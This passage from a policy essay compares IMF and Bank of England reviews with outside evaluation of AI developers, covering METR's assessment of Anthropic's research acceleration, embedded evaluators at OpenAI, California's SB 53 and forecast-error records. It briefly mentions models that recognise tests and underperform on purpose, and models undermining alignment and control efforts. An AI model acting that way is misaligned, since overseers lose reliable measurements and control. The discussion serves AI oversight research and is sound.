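The IMF can also change an action that proves too difficult. In 2022 it reformulated eight actions that had fallen behind. This may be sensible when circumstances have changed, but it makes completion rates from different years harder to compare.

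Four outside panels have reviewed the evaluation office itself. The most recent report, *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), summarises the earlier ones.

| Panel | Finding on the office's influence |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The IMF needed a more systematic way to follow up recommendations, and the office risked becoming bureaucratic and marginal |
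| 2013 | The IMF often failed to carry out recommendations fully, and the Board took too little responsibility for them |
| 2018 | The office had limited influence despite much goodwill, and evaluation was becoming routine |
| 2024 | Follow-up had improved but was still too bureaucratic, with too little strategic direction from management |

The 2024 panel surveyed IMF staff and received 158 replies, a response rate of roughly 10 to 15 percent. More than 30 percent of those who replied thought management was ineffective at carrying out the office's recommendations. About 60 percent considered the office independent, around 20 percentage points fewer than in 2017. Only 10 percent thought working there would help their careers at the IMF. Because so few staff replied, these figures may mostly reflect the views of people who felt strongly. The panel also did not check what happened to individual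 recommendations, so its evidence about the office's influence is largely people's opinions of it.

The panel's own recommendations have been only partly adopted. It asked the office to publish its criteria for choosing topics and to start some evaluations earlier, and the office addressed both in its 2025 evaluation policy. The Board rejected a recommendation about joint work with evaluators at other international institutions, according to the IMF's *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations From The 2024 External Evaluation*. Each panel has found some version of the problem with follow-up, first raised almost twenty years ago, even though the IMF has had a monitoring system since 2007.

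### Four reviews of the Bank of England

Four reviews examined the Bank of England's forecasting or communication in twelve years, so comparing them can show which problems came back. David Stockton, a former head of research at the Federal Reserve, reviewed the MPC's forecasting in 2012. Warsh reviewed the committee's transparency in 2014, the Bank's evaluation office reviewed forecasting again in 2015, and Bernanke reported in 2024.

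The Bank made quick, visible changes after Warsh's review. From August 2015 it published its minutes on the day of each decision instead of about two weeks later. It also agreed to release transcripts after eight years and, once Parliament had changed the law, reduced its meetings from twelve a year to eight.

Advice on forecasting had less lasting effect. Stockton urged the Bank to study its forecast errors more systematically. In 2015 the Bank's evaluation office pointed out that its unemployment forecasts had been too high, and they stayed too high for most of the following decade. Bernanke drew on both of these reviews and still had to repeat much of Stockton's advice about learning from errors.

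The outdated tools he found help to explain why. They made it harder for staff to use forecast errors to improve the models, so a committee that sincerely accepted Stockton's advice could still fail to follow it.

The Bank had introduced COMPASS in 2011, the year before Stockton's review, and then neglected it, so lack of money for a new model was only part of the problem. Unlike building a model, which has an end date, maintaining one competes with every urgent forecast for as long as the Bank uses it.

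### Which advice lasts

One plausible explanation is that institutions adopt advice about procedures more readily than advice that needs lasting investment or a change of culture. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The Bank of England dropped its fan charts and began publishing scenarios while it was still rebuilding its models. The IMF added screening exercises after 2008, but officials still complained that its warnings were unclear. The IMF's *Second Progress Assessment of the Implementation of the Recommendations of the ISR* (2025) reports that the IMF completed 92 percent of the actions that followed a 2022 review of its institutional safeguards, most of them about how it handles disputes with staff.

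That last figure covers about three years, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35 percent annual average for the evaluation office's recommendations. If staff completed 35 percent of the remaining actions each year, they would have finished 73 percent after three years (1 − 0.65³). That still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than the two figures suggest.

Easier changes are not always more likely to be made or to last. Australia's government, which could change the law, replaced the board that set the country's interest rate within two years of the panel's report, although this was much harder than changing a procedure. Meanwhile, some procedures have been neglected or were among the first things to be cut. The Bank of England had to be told more than once to study its forecast errors every year, and the IMF abandoned its assessments of long-term borrowers to save less than $300,000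 a year.

It seems to matter more whether outsiders would notice if the institution stopped. Journalists would ask why if the Bank of England failed to publish its minutes on schedule, but nobody outside the Bank would know if staff cancelled a meeting about forecast errors or left a model untested for a year. Aikman's complaint about the lack of outside scrutiny of the Bank's tools fits this explanation. On this view, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* is more likely to last than the internal work Stockton wanted, provided the Bank publishes it regularly enough for people to notice if an issue doesn't appear.

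This explanation comes from a handful of well-known cases, and the way institutions measure progress may exaggerate the pattern. It is easy to record when a guidance note is published, but hard to tell when staff have stopped being afraid to disagree with their managers. An institution that reports progress by counting completed actions will therefore seem better at changing procedure than culture, even if it works equally hard at both. It also has a reason to respond to advice about culture by producing documents.

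### Do reviews improve anything?

Even an institution that adopted every recommendation might not forecast or decide any better. The ideal test would be to choose some central banks at random for a review, leave the others alone, and compare their later performance. Nobody has done this. Institutions usually order reviews after an unusually bad run, when performance tends to improve with or without a review.

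Comparing the Bank of England's forecast errors with those of outside forecasters would help separate the effect of Bernanke's reforms from that of calmer times. Suppose the Bank's typical error on inflation one year ahead falls by two-thirds, from 3.7 percentage points in 2022–25 to 1.2 over the next four years, while outside forecasters' typical error falls from 4.1 to 1.3. The Bank's advantage would be about 10 percent in both periods, and calmer times could explain almost all of its improvement.

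Comparing the Bank's forecasts with those of other forecasters removes some of the effect of calmer times, but it can hide real improvement. The Bank now publishes its errors and data, so other forecasters can learn from them. If all their forecasts improve by the same proportion, the ratio of the Bank's errors to theirs stays the same. The comparison also doesn't assess interest-rate decisions, and a new policy framework may not face a serious test for many years.

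A more informative test is whether a specific fault goes away after a reviewer names it. The fault in the Bank's unemployment forecasts persisted after the 2015 review, which is good evidence that the review did not fix it. A fault's disappearance is harder to interpret. The IMF's error about budget cuts, for example, may have disappeared from later forecasts only because the cuts had become less harmful.

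An institution could make such tests easier by stating in advance what it expects a reform to achieve. In 2015 the IMF's evaluation office recommended that each policy review include a plan for evaluating the policy later. Management objected that planning the details years ahead was unlikely to be useful, because priorities and circumstances change. The office replied that the IMF only needed to define success in advance and could choose the method later. For the new measure of mission chiefs' tenure, the IMF would have had to set a minimum tenure and state what borrowing governments should notice as a result, before recording the action as complete.

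## Which review practices could serve AI developers and regulators

Leading AI developers already write down some of their tests in advance. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when a model meets a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up its own research, because AI that helps to build its successors could improve faster than people can check it. Deciding whether the company has met that threshold takes judgement, and in 2026 outsiders assessed how well the company had judged.

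### A check on Anthropic's research

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 edition. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions.

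In its August edition, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private edition was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

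The public wording was accurate, but it reported an uncertain estimate as being on the reassuring side of a round number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR published a larger study on the same day, 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let its staff use Anthropic's models free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks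 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The part of this estimate that outsiders can inspect comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, an outsider could not rule out that the acceleration was small. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

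METR also tried to separate the causes of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's factor compares its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR's compares recent progress with an earlier period. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without that extra help would have been 1.2 times the old rate. The extra help would then have multiplied progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, on top of any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. So Anthropic could have been right about "less than two" even if METR was right about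 "twice".

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed in current models. Five days is much shorter than the six months IMF management has after a Board discussion just to present a plan, though the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's position.

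### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Until October 2026 Anthropic had more control over external reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. It made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It gave up its veto over the team's reports but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

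In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors for the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's commitment.

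The table compares three of the arrangements, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for the last two.

| Evaluator and company | Time and staff | What the evaluator studies |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Whether AI is speeding up research |
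| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

Working inside a company matters because some dangers arise long before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, because the trouble began earlier in development. METR, however, did not request or receive the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

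Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR used a similar right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which listed what METR could and could not discuss and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In 2016, the IMF's evaluators similarly reported that they could not find papers on the Greek loan. If evaluators cannot disclose such limits, readers may think a conclusion is better supported than it is.

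Disclosing a redaction does not let anyone check the redacted material. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), its British head, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked again that day, in a letter with the same title, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for withholding material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence.

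Byrne has the better argument, provided his committee can protect the document. It may not be able to, since even specialists are targets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The framework has to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an outsider to conduct the annual review or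 the developer to publish its findings, so a developer can comply by rereading its framework and making no changes.

Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, at least every twelve months and sooner if they have reason for doubt. The code also calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions.

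One provision of the code is close to central bank practice. Signatories estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission's AI Office can see these estimates, but developers do not always have to publish them, and the code has no procedure for scoring them.

Much outside testing remains voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

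### A public record of forecasts and errors

An AI developer could start a record of forecasts like the Bank of England's before its next large training run. For each dangerous-capability test, staff would write down the score they expect, a range, the probability that the model will meet a threshold, and the computing power they assume. They would also fix the version of the test, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts, since each of these can affect the score.

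The developer's safety team could do this with a few days' work per model. The bigger drawback is commercial, because the forecasts would reveal training plans. A developer could avoid most of this problem by publishing them when it releases the model. To prove that nobody had altered them, it could first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can later recompute it from the released text and check whether it matches. A regulator would need to know how many forecasts there were, because otherwise the developer could publish only the accurate ones. The AI Office could begin by scoring the estimates it already receives.

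Independent forecasters have gone further than the developers. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

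The old forecasts were public and included dates and probabilities, so readers can see how far each author moved and why. This is more than the Federal Reserve offered when it revised its framework in 2025. But the new forecast may be worse than the old one. Neither can be scored yet because the outcome is unknown, and the revision relies on a single company whose most important evidence is secret.

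Some shorter-term forecasts already look wrong. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's estimate, and argued that anyone who had to change their mind a great deal had made a mistake earlier. That is too strong, because METR had data on unreleased models, and the public models alone were also consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Whether a forecaster used the available information well depends on when they held the forecast. A forecaster who still expected 1.2 in October had less excuse than one who expected it in January, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 by late September.

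### Taking a missed capability forecast apart

An invented example shows how a developer could learn from its error. The developer will test its next model on 200 simulated cyberattacks, and its framework requires stronger security if the model completes 60 percent of them. The previous model completed 30 percent. From past models, staff estimate that each doubling of computing power adds 5 points and each month of better training methods adds 1. They plan to use four times the computing power, which is two doublings, after six months of work:

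forecast = 30 + (5 × 2) + (1 × 6) = 46

The new model scores 67, so the error is +21 points. A reviewer breaks this error into its components, as the Bank of England's staff did with errors in inflation forecasts.

1. The reviewer retrieves the forecast and checks that the method still gives 46.
2. The developer in fact used eight times the computing power, or three doublings. Putting this in raises the forecast to 51, so extra computing power accounts for 5 points.
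3. The work took eight months, which raises the forecast to 53 and accounts for 2 points.
4. To check the trend, staff train two small models with equal computing power, one with the old methods and one with the new. They conclude that better methods had been adding 2.5 points a month. The extra 1.5 points over eight months account for 12 points.
5. The last 2 points need no explanation. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score of 67 percent is about 3 points.

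Of the 21 points, 12 come from the misjudged trend, 5 from the extra computing power, and 2 from each of the other two causes. The next forecast should therefore assume faster progress from better methods. The developer chose to use more computing power, so it cannot treat those 5 points as bad luck. It should have made a new forecast when it changed the plan.

The record of past errors would also have helped the developer before training. Suppose its earlier forecasts had an RMSE of 10 points and no bias. The threshold of 60 was 14 points above the forecast of 46, or 1.4 times the RMSE, which implies roughly an 8 percent chance of reaching it if errors follow a bell curve. Since stronger security can take months to build, even that chance might justify starting early.

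The method has weak points. Results from small models may not hold for large ones. New methods may also work better with more computing power, in which case the split depends on which change the reviewer puts in first. A percentage score also stops being useful near the top, because a developer that forecasts 97 percent and gets 98 learns almost nothing about the model. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

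METR's study of Anthropic is a real example of a decomposition, and it shows why old records matter. Adding other companies' models lowered METR's estimate, but METR could not tell whether this was because Anthropic's earlier models had scored too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests. Dated forecasts and results from fixed versions of the tests would have narrowed down the cause. Staff could do most of the work in a few weeks per model, though training the comparison models would add computing costs.

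### An evaluation office and a board that must reply

Most AI evaluators negotiate the subject and period of their review with the company, and depend on it for another invitation. An AI developer could instead set up a permanent evaluation office and protect its director, budget and access to documents and staff in the same way the IMF does for its own evaluation office. Management would have to reply to each report, and the company's board would publish which recommendations it accepted and, a year later, what had resulted from them.

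If each AI researcher cost $1 million a year, a review office with 18 posts, like the IMF's, would cost $18 million a year. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which suggests that donors could pay for several such offices. A smaller developer could share an office with others or use one run by a regulator.

The IMF's board is the hardest part for an AI company to copy. Its directors represent member countries, including those harmed by the IMF's mistakes. A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, who may gain from releasing a model that puts other people at risk. The directors could reply to every recommendation and still reject the expensive ones. A regulator should therefore receive the same reports as the board and be able to require the company to reply to it directly.

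Access would be of little use to reviewers unless the developer also kept a record of why it decided to train or release a model, what its staff forecast and who disagreed. Reviewers could then apply Svensson's *ex ante* test to the decision.

### Scheduled reviews with outside critics

California's law and the EU code already provide for annual reviews. A developer could make these reviews more useful by publishing its questions beforehand and inviting critics to respond, as the Federal Reserve did in 2019. The reviews should also cover the framework's main goals. The Federal Reserve has twice excluded its 2 percent inflation goal from review, and an AI developer would make a similar mistake if it discussed how to measure a threshold but never whether the threshold is in the right place.

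AI can change a lot in a year, so the developer could also set a trigger for an earlier review. In the invented example, staff missed by 21 points, when their typical miss was 10. They could have agreed in advance to bring the review forward after any miss of more than 20 points.

Frequent reviews are risky because a developer could loosen a threshold just as a model is about to meet it. It would help to require the developer to publish how the model performed against the old threshold before proposing a new one.

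Outsiders could also review several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A joint review makes it harder for any one company to set the questions, and it shows whether a weakness is common to the industry. It takes more people than a review of one company, but still few by the standards of these companies. The six people from Apollo Research who spent four months at OpenAI did the equivalent of two years of one person's work.

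### Scenarios for the opposite problem

In 2020 the Federal Reserve designed a framework for low inflation, but then faced high inflation. AI developers could make the same mistake by rewriting their frameworks around whatever last surprised them. The left-hand column of the table lists recent concerns, and the other columns list what a review might test.

| Recent concern | Opposite problem | Question for the framework |
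|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more than expected | The acceleration fades after a single jump | What evidence would let the developer lift its restrictions? |
| Models do so well that the tests stop being informative | Models recognise a test and do badly on purpose | What would trigger a threshold if the scores stayed low? |
| Models cause trouble inside the company, before release | A model looks safe inside but causes trouble once customers run thousands of copies | Who would notice, and could the developer withdraw it? |
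| A safeguard has a gap that nobody notices | A safeguard blocks so much ordinary work that staff find ways round it | Who would tell the safety team? |

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for dangerous requests and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is.

Executives would work through each scenario on paper and say what the framework would require. If they dislike the answer, they can change the framework before they are under pressure. People from outside the company should write some of the scenarios, because staff may share the assumption that needs testing. A regulator could give every developer the same scenarios, as bank regulators do when they test whether banks could survive a severe recession. This practice probably takes the least effort of the five, since a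 first attempt needs only a few days of senior people's time.

### Does the comparison with finance hold?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of borrowing oversight practices from finance. In September 2026 he proposed that evaluators work inside every leading AI company, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has.

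Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor but Anthropic invited METR and could stop doing so. The complaint about staffing is also reasonable, because two and a half people assess the research of a whole company. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and in November readers learnt that the private report was less reassuring than the public one.

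Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, and she thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young to supply one. Companies do not make standardised, verifiable claims about risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the tests. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

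The lack of a rulebook for AI counts more heavily against copying bank supervision than against copying the reviews of central banks. Bernanke had no rulebook for a good forecast either. He needed access, a record of past errors and comparisons with other forecasters. But central bank reviewers also had an agreed quantity to score, which AI reviewers lack. People roughly agree on what inflation means, and a statistical office measures it without the central bank's help. AI developers often choose their own tests, run them and mark the results. An independent body could set some common tests and keep the questions secret, but the scores would still only measure what a model can do. Harm also depends on who uses the model and which safeguards hold, so a developer could forecast every score perfectly and still be badly wrong about the danger.

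The Bank of England loses no business when it publishes its errors and its code, but an AI developer that admits a large mistake may lose customers to a rival that made the same mistake and kept quiet. Developers will therefore tend to volunteer less about the mistakes that matter most. A law requiring all large developers to publish the same record would remove most of this competitive disadvantage.

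But a law would not settle the argument about secrecy. Anthropic says its redactions are partly for safety. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. The redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material the safety reason covers. Someone with no stake in the company should read the full text and judge that. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress use its legal power to demand the evidence.

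Reviews can also take too long. IMF evaluations have taken about 23 months on average, and most of an AI company's models would be obsolete by then. METR published its assessment only a week after finishing its work at Anthropic. But it assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and by the time of publication, sixteen weeks after that date, the company had newer ones. Faster reviews are shallower, and an error record built on last year's models may not apply to this year's. Developers can reduce the delay by giving evaluators continuous access, but the evaluators then need enough staff to follow every model.

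The most serious difference is that economic institutions survived the failures they learnt from. The 2008 crisis did enormous damage, but the IMF could still investigate it and governments could still read the findings. Cotra notes that a number of AI researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. If the first loss of control were irreversible, nobody could review it. Years without such a failure would be weak evidence of safety, just as years without a financial crisis are.

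Reviewers of AI developers therefore have to learn mostly from near misses and from decisions that turned out well. After the eleven-month gap at Anthropic, for example, a reviewer could ask how many dangerous requests got through and what a skilled attacker could have done with the answers. A regulator who learns from such a review that a model is dangerous also needs the power to stop its use the same day, whereas the Federal Reserve could raise interest rates late and still bring inflation down.
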